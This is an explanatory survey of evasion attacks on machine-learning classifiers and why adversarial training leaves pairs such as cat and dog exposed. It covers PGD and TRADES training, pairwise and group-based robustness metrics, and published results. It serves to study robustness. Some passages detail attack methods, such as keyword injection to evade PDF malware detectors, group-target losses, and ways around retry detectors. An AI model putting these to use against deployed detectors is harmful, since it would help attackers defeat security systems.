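# Why adversarial training leaves some class pairs open to evasion

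## Evasion attacks, adversarial training and class pairs

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and trucks, or files into harmless and malicious. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input after training has finished so that the classifier mislabels it. Adversarial training makes these attacks succeed less often on average by training the classifier on altered inputs with their correct labels. However, attacks still succeed at high rates for some pairs of true class and wrong class, such as cat and dog in image recognition.

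*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning, along with poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data instead.

### A panda and a PDF file

The best-known image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda and computed, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the error of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. Then they moved every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that raised the error, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person still sees the same panda, but the network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon, as OpenAI recounts. Its confidence was 57.7% for "panda"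 before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it, according to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019).

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked malware detectors that classify a PDF file by how often certain keywords occur in its structure. They allowed the attacker only to add keywords, because removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. A linear detector, which multiplies each count by a weight and sums the results, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. The attack was crude, since against a linear detector it amounts to adding the single most heavily weighted keyword repeatedly. Attackers who did not know the detector's weights, and trained a substitute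 on 100 files of their own, did only slightly worse. A later survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), reports the same result as fewer than ten injected keywords.

Class pairs are ordered because the direction of an error can matter. A malware author, for example, wants malicious files to be classified as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse. Each pair consists of a source class (the input's true class) and a target class (the wrong class the attacker wants it assigned to). Cat to dog and dog to cat are therefore separate pairs, and a classifier with ten classes has 90 pairs.

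### Budgets, norms and targets

Any classifier fails if the attacker may change the input at will, since the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a limit on how much the attacker may change the input, called the perturbation budget and written ε. An adversarial example is an input altered within that budget so that the classifier errs while the true label stays the same. Because the true label must stay the same, ε can't be too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can label a uniformly grey image.

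A budget needs a measure of size, and the usual measures are norms of the difference between the two inputs:

- The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel. Every pixel may move, but none by more than ε.
- The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can spend the budget on a few large changes or on many small ones.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. In the PDF experiment it equals the number of keywords added.

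There is no single correct distance metric. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, presents separate attacks for three metrics used in earlier work. Much of the research on adversarial training uses the max norm and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (six animals and four kinds of vehicle). The usual budget in that setting is 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values, which papers also write as 8/255 or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

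Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class by raising the classifier's loss (the penalty that training reduces) on the true label. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, for instance by lowering the loss on that label. The altered input need not look like the target class. When Biggio and colleagues pushed a handwritten "3" towards "7", their plain attack reliably fooled the classifier, but the image only weakly resembled a 7. It looked like a mixture of the two digits only after they added a term that rewards similarity to real 7s.

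### The min-max objective

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on an equal mix of clean inputs and inputs altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack behind the panda example. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this training reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, because random changes mostly cancel out and seldom move an input in a harmful direction.

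But the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large budget, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step examples and had no robustness at all against an attack that takes several steps. They proposed to define the goal first and derive the training from it. The goal is to find the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

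Here x is an input, y its true label, L the loss, δ the attacker's change to the input, S the set of changes the budget permits, and E the average over the data. The attacker looks for the permitted change that gives the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average (the outer minimum).

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10 a training step runs as follows. For each image in a small batch, PGD starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how the loss responds to a change in each one, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now moved more than ε from its original value, PGD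 puts it back at the limit. In symbols,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the return to the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. The model then receives the altered image with its original, correct label, and an ordinary gradient update changes the weights so that the loss on that image falls. For the next batch PGD attacks the updated model, so the training examples keep pace with it.

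Adversarial training treats the attacked image as a fixed training example, even though the attack depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, supports this by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because standard networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training and 100,000 restarts of PGD from random points around the same image ended at very similar loss values. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD.

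Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still labelled correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps, so more than half of the test images were mislabelled under this attack. In *GF-Score* (April 2026), Shah, Visavadiya and Padala still call adversarial training the dominant defence.

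### TRADES and its weight β

The loss of clean accuracy led to a widely used variant. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

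min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. In the second term, f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x, x′ ranges over all inputs within the budget around x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two such lists differ. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ; *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) uses the β and KL notation.) PGD now searches for the nearby input that changes the model's output most, whether or not the original output was correct. It starts from a tiny random nudge to x, because at x itself the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so PGD would have no direction to move in.

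With β at zero, TRADES is ordinary training. Raising β gives more weight to stable outputs and less to correct labels on clean images. Zhang and colleagues measured the exchange on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, at ε = 0.031 and under 20-step PGD:

| β | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

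In TRADES, the weight β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes at low values of β. Raising β from 3 to 5 adds about one point of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by two. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy, against 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack, but its clean accuracy was a little over two points lower. Because β applies equally to every example, it cannot be adjusted for a single class or pair of classes.

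### Why one pair can fail while another holds

A linear classifier shows how two pairs can fare differently under the same budget. It gives each class k a score, wₖ · x + bₖ, where wₖ is a list of weights, one per pixel, and bₖ is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. Take an input of class s that the classifier labels correctly, and let the margin m be the score of s minus the score of some other class t. To close that margin under the max norm, the attacker moves each pixel by ε, upwards where t has the larger weight and downwards where s has. Every pixel then contributes ε times the absolute difference between its two weights, and the contributions add up. The smallest budget at which t draws level with s is therefore

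ε* = m / Σᵢ |wₛ,ᵢ − wₜ,ᵢ|

and any larger change puts t ahead.

Suppose the absolute weight differences sum to 10 and the budget is 8/255, about 0.031. An input with a margin of 0.6 needs a change of 0.06 per pixel, so it holds. An input with a margin of 0.2 needs only 0.02, and it fails. The sum in the denominator matters as much as the margin does. If it were 5 instead of 10, the second input would need 0.04 and would hold too. Swapping s and t leaves the denominator as it was, so in a linear model any difference between cat to dog and dog to cat has to come from the margins of the inputs. (A third class may overtake both s and t along the way. The input is then misclassified anyway, but a targeted attack towards t may need more than ε*.)

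The formula follows from an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, who observed that the effect of a max-norm change grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays tiny. In their test on a linear model that tells 3s from 7s in MNIST, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also noted that, with more than two classes, usually no single change lines up with the weights of every class. The change that best makes a classifier mistake a cat for a dog differs from the one that best makes it mistake the cat for a ship, and the sizes of change needed can be very different.

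Deep networks are not linear, so the formula does not apply to them exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly close to an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing where a network switches from one linear piece to the next. Inputs and their adversarial versions lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The rough idea probably still holds: a pair is open to evasion when the true class's lead in score over the other class is small compared with how quickly an attacker can reduce it.

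Neither training objective treats class pairs separately. Both average over examples, and both use an untargeted inner search, which accepts any perturbation that raises the loss or changes the output. Suppose a test set has ten equally large classes, and the model's only errors under attack are that it classifies half of the cats as dogs. Robust accuracy would be 95%, a high average that hides how vulnerable the cat-to-dog pair is.

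A classifier can sometimes achieve the lowest average robust error by failing completely on one class. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy problem in which the inputs lie on a line, cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels, "positive" and "negative". A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can push practically every input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has the lowest possible robust error, 50%, because it gets every negative input wrong even without an attack but no attack can change its answer on the positive ones. Something similar happened in practice when Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, and the networks learned to predict one fixed class for every input. They attributed this to a lack of capacity, and larger networks avoid the problem.

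Large networks still leave some class pairs much more exposed than others. Tian and colleagues, who found that cats and dogs were still frequently confused after adversarial training, note that earlier analyses had looked only at robustness averaged over all classes. Five years later, Shah and colleagues likewise object that researchers almost always report a single aggregate score, which conceals how robustness varies across classes. A low average loss does not guarantee that any particular pair is robust. Which pairs stay exposed after adversarial training, and why, remains an open question.

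## Measuring attack success pair by pair

To find out which pairs an attacker can exploit, researchers attack each pair separately and count the successes. The pairwise attack success rate is the share of inputs of one source class that a targeted attack moves into one target class. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a study of classifiers for radio signals, writes it as

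A(s, t) = (number of inputs x of class s with l(x + r) = t) / Nₛ

where r is the attacker's change, l is the label the classifier gives, and Nₛ is the number of inputs of class s. A table of A(s, t) for all pairs has one row per source class and one column per target class.

### Digits that are hard to leave or hard to reach

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tabulated attack success for each pair of handwritten digits. They attacked LeNet, an early image-recognition network, trained on 60,000 MNIST images with no defence.

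Papernot and colleagues' attack changes a few pixels as much as possible, whereas the max-norm attacks used in most adversarial training change every pixel slightly. It computes how brightening each pixel would change each of the network's ten outputs. It looks for two pixels that, brightened together, raise the output for the target digit and lower the sum of the other nine. It sets the best two to full brightness, recomputes everything and repeats. The attack stops when the network outputs the target digit or when the percentage of changed pixels, called the distortion, reaches 14.5%. In a separate test, people read about 90% of the altered digits correctly at distortions below 14.29% and only 71% above that level, so the limit roughly preserves the true label.

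They pushed 30,000 images towards each of the nine wrong digits, which makes 270,000 attacks. Of these, 97.10% succeeded, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The pair study used the 90,000 attacks that started from test images:

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| To leave (source digit) | 0, 2, 8 | 1, 7, 9 |
| To reach (target digit) | 1, 7 | 0, 8, 9 |

It is much easier to make the classifier mistake a 1 or a 7 for another digit than to make it mistake another digit for a 1 or a 7. Part of this difference probably comes from the attack, which can only add ink. Adding ink can turn a 1 into an 8 but can't erase the loops of an 8. When Papernot and colleagues removed ink instead, success fell to 64.7%. A table for that attack could look quite different.

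The radio study also found that the table depends on the attack. Under PGD, some signal types were much easier than others to push signals out of or into. Attacks that do not tailor the change to each signal pushed the classifier towards a small set of output classes, and were far less effective at making it output a chosen class.

Papernot and colleagues made a second table with the average distortion of the successful attacks on each pair. It largely mirrored the success table: the column for digit 1 had the highest distortions and the lowest success rates. Pairs that need more changed pixels run into the 14.5% limit more often. But an average over successes leaves out the failures, which makes the hard pairs look easier than they are. They therefore combined the two tables into a hardness measure,

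H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε(s, t, τ) is the average distortion at which the attack reaches that rate. (In this formula ε is a measured distortion and not a budget.) To estimate the integral, they ran the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and added up the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose the average distortion for a pair rises from 0 to 2% by the time half the attacks succeed, and to 4% when all of them do. With straight lines between those points, the area under the curve, which is the pair's hardness, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. A pair that needs twice the distortion throughout has a hardness of 4. But if attacks on the first pair never succeeded more than half the time, the integral would stop at one half and the hardness would be only 0.5, making the pair look easier when it is actually harder. The measure therefore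 ranks pairs fairly only when nearly every attack succeeds within the largest distortion limit. That is plausible for an undefended digit network when the attack can change 38.3% of the pixels, but not for an adversarially trained network under a small distortion limit.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during each attack to see which stage required the extra distortion. An attack first has to stop the source class from being the most probable, then make the target class the most probable. For pairs with high distortion, the attack had to change more pixels to complete the first stage, but the number of further changes needed to reach the target was similar across pairs. Papernot and colleagues connect the difference in the first stage with the network's confidence, which is higher for some source classes than for others.

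The target still matters, since the table's values vary strongly from column to column. This is probably because the attacker chooses pixels with the target in mind from the first step, so how hard it is to move an image out of class 8 depends on whether the attacker is aiming for a 1 or a 9.

All of these measures require the attacks to be run first. For a prediction in advance, Papernot and colleagues define the adversarial distance from an input X to a target class t:

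A(X, t) = 1 − (share of pixels whose brightening raises the output for t and lowers the sum of the others)

If 80 of the 784 pixels qualify, the adversarial distance is about 0.90. A distance closer to 1 means the attacker starts with fewer useful pixels. The researchers averaged the distance over 1,000 images, and the resulting table looked much like the hardness table, although they compared the two only by eye. They also propose defining a whole network's robustness as the smallest adversarial distance over all inputs and targets, so that it depends on the weakest combination rather than the average.

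### Where an attack lands and what it can reach

Researchers often publish a robust confusion matrix, which is easy to mistake for a table of pairwise success rates. It compares each input's true class with the class the model predicts after an untargeted attack, so each input counts in exactly one cell. In a table of targeted success rates, the same input can count in several cells, because the attacker tries each target separately and may succeed with more than one.

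Take three cat images and an attacker who finds every change that works within the budget:

| Image | Wrong classes within reach | Prediction after an untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat A | dog, frog, deer | dog |
| Cat B | dog, frog | dog |
| Cat C | none | cat |

In the robust confusion matrix, the cat row has 67% for dog, 33% for cat and 0% for frog. In the targeted matrix, it has 67% for dog, 67% for frog and 33% for deer. The targeted attack succeeds as often from cat to frog as from cat to dog, but the confusion matrix has 0% for frog because the untargeted attack ended at dog every time it succeeded. With ten classes, a row of the targeted matrix can sum to anything from 0% to 900%, while a row of the confusion matrix always sums to 100%.

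A high value in a confusion matrix cell is good evidence that the pair is open, since the attack did reach the other class, but a low value is only weak evidence that the pair is closed.

You can derive untargeted results from targeted ones, but not the reverse. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) counts how many wrong classes the attacker can reach from each image, from none to all nine. The images with a count of zero are the ones that survive an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. With a perfect attacker, the untargeted success rate for a source class is at least the highest cell in that class's row of the targeted matrix and at most the sum of the row.

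Accuracy under a targeted attack differs from the attack's failure rate, because an attack that misses its target may still make the classifier err. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports both numbers in its test of a proposed defence for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a budget of 16/255, the attack reached a randomly chosen target 98.6% of the time, and the model still gave the correct label 0.6% of the time. In the remaining 0.8% of cases, the model predicted another wrong class.

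An attack can cause many misclassifications but rarely produce the intended class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, attacked models they could not inspect by computing the image changes on their own models. One attack, meant to get images classified as large vehicles, caused a misclassification 59.9% of the time but reached the intended class only 2.1% of the time.

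Studies also differ in which inputs they start from. Inkawhich and colleagues used only images that the model had labelled correctly before the attack. The radio study's formula divides by all inputs of the source class. If a model already takes 10% of cats for dogs, a rate over all cats will normally count those errors as attack successes, even though the attack didn't cause them. Rates from two papers may therefore differ even when the models are equally robust.

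### What an average over 90 pairs hides

Consider a classifier with ten classes and 90 pairs. Suppose a targeted attack succeeds 2% of the time on 88 of the pairs and 60% of the time on the other two, cat to dog and dog to cat. The mean is

(88 × 2% + 2 × 60%) / 90 ≈ 3.3%

Attacks that aim to get cats labelled as dogs succeed more than half the time on this model, but someone who sees only the mean success rate would conclude that targeted attacks almost never work.

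Untargeted robust accuracy would look worse but wouldn't identify the vulnerable pairs either. An attacker who accepts any wrong class succeeds on between 60% and 76% of cat images (76% is 60% plus eight times 2%), and the same range applies to dogs. For each of the other eight classes, the range is 2% to 18%. Averaged over equally large classes, robust accuracy is between about 70% and 86%, depending on how often the same image is vulnerable to several target classes. A second model could have the same robust accuracy with its errors spread evenly over all 90 pairs.

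Many evaluations of targeted attacks draw the target class at random for each input. This weights every pair equally, so they would measure a success rate close to the mean of 3.3%. A random draw also leaves few attempts per pair. With 1,000 test images per class, as in CIFAR-10, each pair gets about 111 attempts, and a true rate of 60% would have a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Trying all nine targets on every image gives each pair 1,000 attempts but takes nine times as much computation. With 1,000 classes, there are 999,000 pairs, and trying every target on every image takes 999 times as much computation as trying one.

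Reporting results by source class is a partial remedy. Shah and colleagues split a certified robustness score into one score per class. Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, those with better overall scores tended to have wider gaps between their strongest and weakest classes, so a rise in the average doesn't necessarily mean that the weak classes have caught up. In the invented example, a breakdown by class would show that cats and dogs are weak, but not that cats are misclassified as dogs rather than frogs.

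### Counting only the pairs that matter

Some pairs matter more to a defender than others. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a matrix that assigns a cost to each pair of source and target classes. For a malware detector, labeling a malicious program harmless might have a cost of 10, and the reverse error a cost of zero. An input counts as robust if no permitted change can move it into a target class with a non-zero cost.

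The 2018 paper checks this with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers every permitted change to an input. The share of inputs without a certificate is an upper bound on a pair's true attack success rate, because some of those inputs may be safe even though the method can't prove it. The measured attack success is a lower bound, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same kind of cost matrix with a different certification method.

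*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) starts from the attacker's goal, which can involve several misclassifications at once. It gives two main cases.

In the traffic-sign case, an attacker wants a self-driving car to brake suddenly so that the car behind hits it. The source can be any speed-limit sign. The target can be any of the three signs that require an immediate stop (stop, no entry and no vehicles) or any speed limit no higher than half the real one. A 20 km/h sign therefore has three useful targets, and a 120 km/h sign has seven. Mistaking a 120 sign for a 100 sign counts as an error in untargeted robust accuracy, but it doesn't help this attacker.

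In the bank-vault case, the vault opens when a face-recognition system has identified three different members of staff. The burglars must impersonate any three of them, and it doesn't matter which burglar impersonates which employee. A measure that scores one image at a time doesn't fit this goal, because three successful impersonations of the same employee would not open the vault.

Lin and colleagues define their metric through an experiment, in the style that cryptographers use to define security:

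1. A generator draws a set of inputs, for instance one photograph of each burglar.
2. The attacker, who has full access to the model, returns altered versions of some or all of them.
3. For each altered input, the experimenter notes the true class of the original and the class the model now predicts. Together these form a set of source-target pairs.
4. The attacker wins if this set is on a list of winning sets, written I, and if every change stays within the permitted limit.

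Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker loses. The list I defines the attacker's goal as one or more winning sets of class pairs. If I contains only the set {(cat, dog)}, the attacker's chance of winning is the pairwise success rate for cat to dog. For an untargeted attack, I contains every pair as a separate set. In the traffic-sign case, it contains only the pairs that make a car brake. In the vault case, each winning set contains several pairs whose targets include enough different employees.

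Lin and colleagues write that they found no earlier defences designed for goals other than the usual targeted and untargeted ones. The 2018 work on cost matrices is close to a counterexample, since it proposes a way to train classifiers against attacks on chosen class pairs. Lin and colleagues do seem to be the first to consider goals that combine several inputs.

### Models that look alike on the standard metrics

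To check whether the new metric adds information beyond the ones already in use, Lin and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. For each combination of network architecture and norm, they trained 100 models on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then measured accuracy on clean images, untargeted robustness, targeted robustness and group-based robustness for the braking attack.

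Group-based robustness had a weak or negligible correlation with each of the other three metrics in every combination, with coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4. It also varied more across models than the other metrics did in most combinations. Two models with nearly the same robust accuracy could differ widely in how easily an attacker could make them misclassify a speed limit sign as a stop sign.

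The correlations may be low partly because the 100 models in a group are near-copies of one another. Their standard metrics vary little, and correlations tend to be weak when one of the quantities hardly changes. The metrics would probably correlate much more strongly across very different models, such as models with and without adversarial training. But they gave little guidance for choosing among similar models, which is a common situation in practice.

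They also kept each model fixed and varied the groups, drawing many random sets of source and target classes. They did this for three adversarially trained models, one that recognizes the faces of 60 people and two for ImageNet. Group-based robustness varied widely on each model, and targeted or untargeted robustness sometimes fell outside its range.

### Two losses for attacking a group of targets

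An attacker can try each target in a group in turn, but with 50 targets this takes 50 times as long as a single targeted attack. Picking one target at random is fast but misses most of the opportunities. Lin and colleagues designed two loss functions for attacking the whole group in one run.

Both build on an existing loss for targeted attacks. Write Zᵢ for the score the model gives class i, and T for the group of targets. For a single target t, the existing loss adds up the amounts by which other classes score higher than t, so it reaches zero exactly when t has the highest score. (A tiny constant, left out here, breaks ties.) The two new losses are

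MDMAX = Σ over i outside T of max(0, Zᵢ − highest Z in T)

MDMUL = Σ over t in T of ln( Σ over i outside T of max(0, Zᵢ − Zₜ) )

MDMAX pushes towards whichever target currently has the highest score, while MDMUL pushes towards all targets at once, and hardest towards the closest. Suppose the targets are "30 km/h" and "stop", and a 60 km/h sign scores 9 for its true class, 7 for "30 km/h", 4 for "stop" and below 4 for every other class. The gaps to close are 2 and 5. MDMAX counts only the gap of 2. MDMUL pulls on each gap in proportion to one divided by its size, so "30 km/h" gets a pull of 1/2 and "stop" a pull of 1/5. As soon as any gap closes, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the attack has succeeded.

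MDMAX was faster than trying every target by a factor roughly equal to the number of targets. With 50 targets, a batch of 64 face images took 846 seconds when the attacker tried every target and 15 seconds with MDMAX. The advantage is smaller if the exhaustive attacker stops working on an image once it has succeeded, which took 58 seconds per face image, compared with 2.6 for MDMAX.

The fast attacks miss some successes. On traffic signs, attacks using the new losses succeeded between 0.62 and 1.04 times as often as trying every target, and on faces the ratio fell as low as 0.30. They always outperformed attacks on a randomly chosen target, by a factor of more than seven on ImageNet. They are therefore useful for finding weak groups quickly, but a low success rate under MDMAX is not enough to call a group of pairs safe. Lin and colleagues measured robustness by trying every target, and used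 the faster losses in a modified form of adversarial training.

### Choosing promising pairs first

The burglars in the vault case have another problem. They may get only a few attempts before an alarm goes off, so they need to know which burglar should impersonate which employee. Lin and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the combinations:

- **Past success by class pair.** The attacker runs targeted attacks on a separate set of images beforehand, builds a matrix of pairwise success rates, and starts with the highest cell.
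- **Loss before the attack.** The attacker passes each unaltered image through the model once and computes the single-target loss for every target. A small loss means that the target is already close to winning.
- **Loss after one step.** The attacker takes one step of the attack towards each target before comparing the losses.

Lin and colleagues also combined the matrix with either loss, multiplying the loss by one minus the past success rate. In every case the attacker skips employees the group has already impersonated. For the tests with many identities, they used ImageNet classes in place of people, because they could not find or train a robust face-recognition model for that many people.

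The next table shows how many attempts the attacker needed, as a percentage of the attempts needed when picking combinations at random. The ranges come from varying how many identities the attacker had to impersonate.

| Test | Matrix of past success only | Most efficient strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, attacker wears patterned glasses | 13–60% | 12–49% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean norm | 24–93% | 0.8–4.5% |
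| ImageNet, max norm | 11–89% | 1.3–9.4% |

Choosing by the matrix alone always beat choosing at random. Pairs that were weak on one set of images tended to be weak on new images too, so pairwise success rates reflect a stable property of the model and not just the test images. But on ImageNet, the loss for the individual image was a far better guide, and adding the matrix to it made almost no difference. Inputs within a class pair vary a lot, so an attacker who can query the model about a particular image learns more from that than from the class average.

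Lin and colleagues calculated these savings only from draws in which the attacker could eventually impersonate enough identities, so the percentages measure how quickly a capable attacker succeeds, not how often the vault can be opened. The results changed little when they required at least one manager among the impersonated staff, or when they allowed each burglar only one impersonation.

### Attackers who pick their input or try again

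An attacker who doesn't care which source class to use can pick the weakest one. Inkawhich and colleagues measured how much this choice helps an attacker who knows neither the model's weights nor its training images, and whose own models have no classes in common with it. For instance, the attacker might alter an image so that their own models classify it as a lizard, hoping that the model under attack will classify it as a snake.

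At a budget of 16/255, this attack succeeded 56.5% of the time, averaged over source classes and the six attacked models. By source class, success ranged from 84% for monkeys to 32% for clothing. For the target "beetle", it ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. The most successful source class differed between the two targets, so success depends on the pair and not just on the source class. Inkawhich and colleagues do not describe any of the models as adversarially trained, and their budget is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the size of the differences may not carry over to defended models.

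The choice of target matters about as much. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked publicly available classifiers for CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, without using those classifiers to compute the changes to the images. On one ResNet, a standard type of image network, the attack got images classified as "bicycle" 95.3% of the time when that was the target, but as "road" only 14.6% of the time. The success rate for "road" stayed below 27% on all five architectures tested. The paper suggests that the model recognises some classes by features such as colour, which an adversarial change can't easily reproduce.

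Being able to choose the class pair matters more when the attacker can make several attempts and needs only one success. Suppose an attacker tries three different images on the invented classifier described earlier, where the average success rate is 3.3%, and the attempts are independent. At the average rate, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. For a pair with a 2% success rate it is 6%, and for cat to dog it is 94%.

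An attacker who can keep trying the same image succeeds more often than a standard evaluation suggests. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with untargeted PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. In a standard evaluation, the model labelled 82.6% of clean images and 51.6% of attacked images correctly. They then took 100 images that the model had classified correctly and let the attacker continue until the label changed. The attacker succeeded on all 100, needing 6.9 rounds on average, compared with 2.2 for a model without adversarial training.

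The two results are hard to reconcile if the budget stayed the same. In the standard evaluation, roughly 62% of the images that the model first classified correctly survived the attack, so about 62 of the 100 should have been difficult to break. Restarting PGD probably wouldn't have broken all of them, because the loss varied little between restarts in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. More likely, the changes built up from round to round. If each round is one step of 2/255, seven rounds can move a pixel by 14/255, and Eykholt and colleagues do not state whether the attack stayed within 8/255 of the original image. Their experiment is better read as a measure of how much longer adversarial training delays a persistent attacker than as proof that every image can be broken at the stated budget.

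They also tested how well a defender can limit retries by detecting them. Successive queries in a PGD attack are nearly identical, and a simple detector that flags such queries cut the attacker's wins on the adversarially trained model from 100 to 6. The attacker won 7 times against Blacklight, a more elaborate detector that remembered the last 50 queries, and 25 times when it sent 35 harmless images between attempts.

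## Which pairs stay open after adversarial training

The pairs that stay open are mostly similar classes, such as cat and dog, automobile and truck, or airplane and ship. Tian and colleagues were the first to document this systematically, in 2021. They adversarially trained networks on six image datasets and broke the errors down by class. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10).

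### Automobiles hold, cats fail

On CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues compared four training methods on a WideResNet, a large network that is common in this field. Two of the methods are the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES. The other two are later variants: MART puts extra weight on images that the model misclassifies, and HE (hypersphere embedding) makes the model compare features by their direction and ignore their length. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, at a budget of 0.031, was as follows:

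| Class | PGD training | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
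| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| **All classes** | 52.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

After PGD training, the model correctly labels 52.1% of all attacked images, including 71.6% of automobiles but only 25.3% of cats. An attacker who wants a cat labelled as any other class therefore succeeds about three times out of four.

Robust accuracy for birds, cats, deer and dogs is below the overall figure under every method, while the other six classes are always above it. The later methods help cats, whose robust accuracy rises by 9.2 percentage points between PGD training and HE, compared with 8.6 overall. But the gap between automobiles and cats barely changes (46.3 points with PGD training, 44.8 with HE), and cats account for about 16% of all errors under every method, when an even share would be 10%.

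Tian and colleagues repeated the test with four other attacks: one-step FGSM, an attack using a loss from Carlini and Wagner, an attack computed on a separate undefended network, and one that only queries the model's outputs. Automobiles had the highest robust accuracy and cats the lowest in all 20 combinations of training method and attack. Some of the margins were very narrow. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the TRADES model scored 38.5% on cats and 39.0% on birds, a difference of one image in a test that used 200 images per class.

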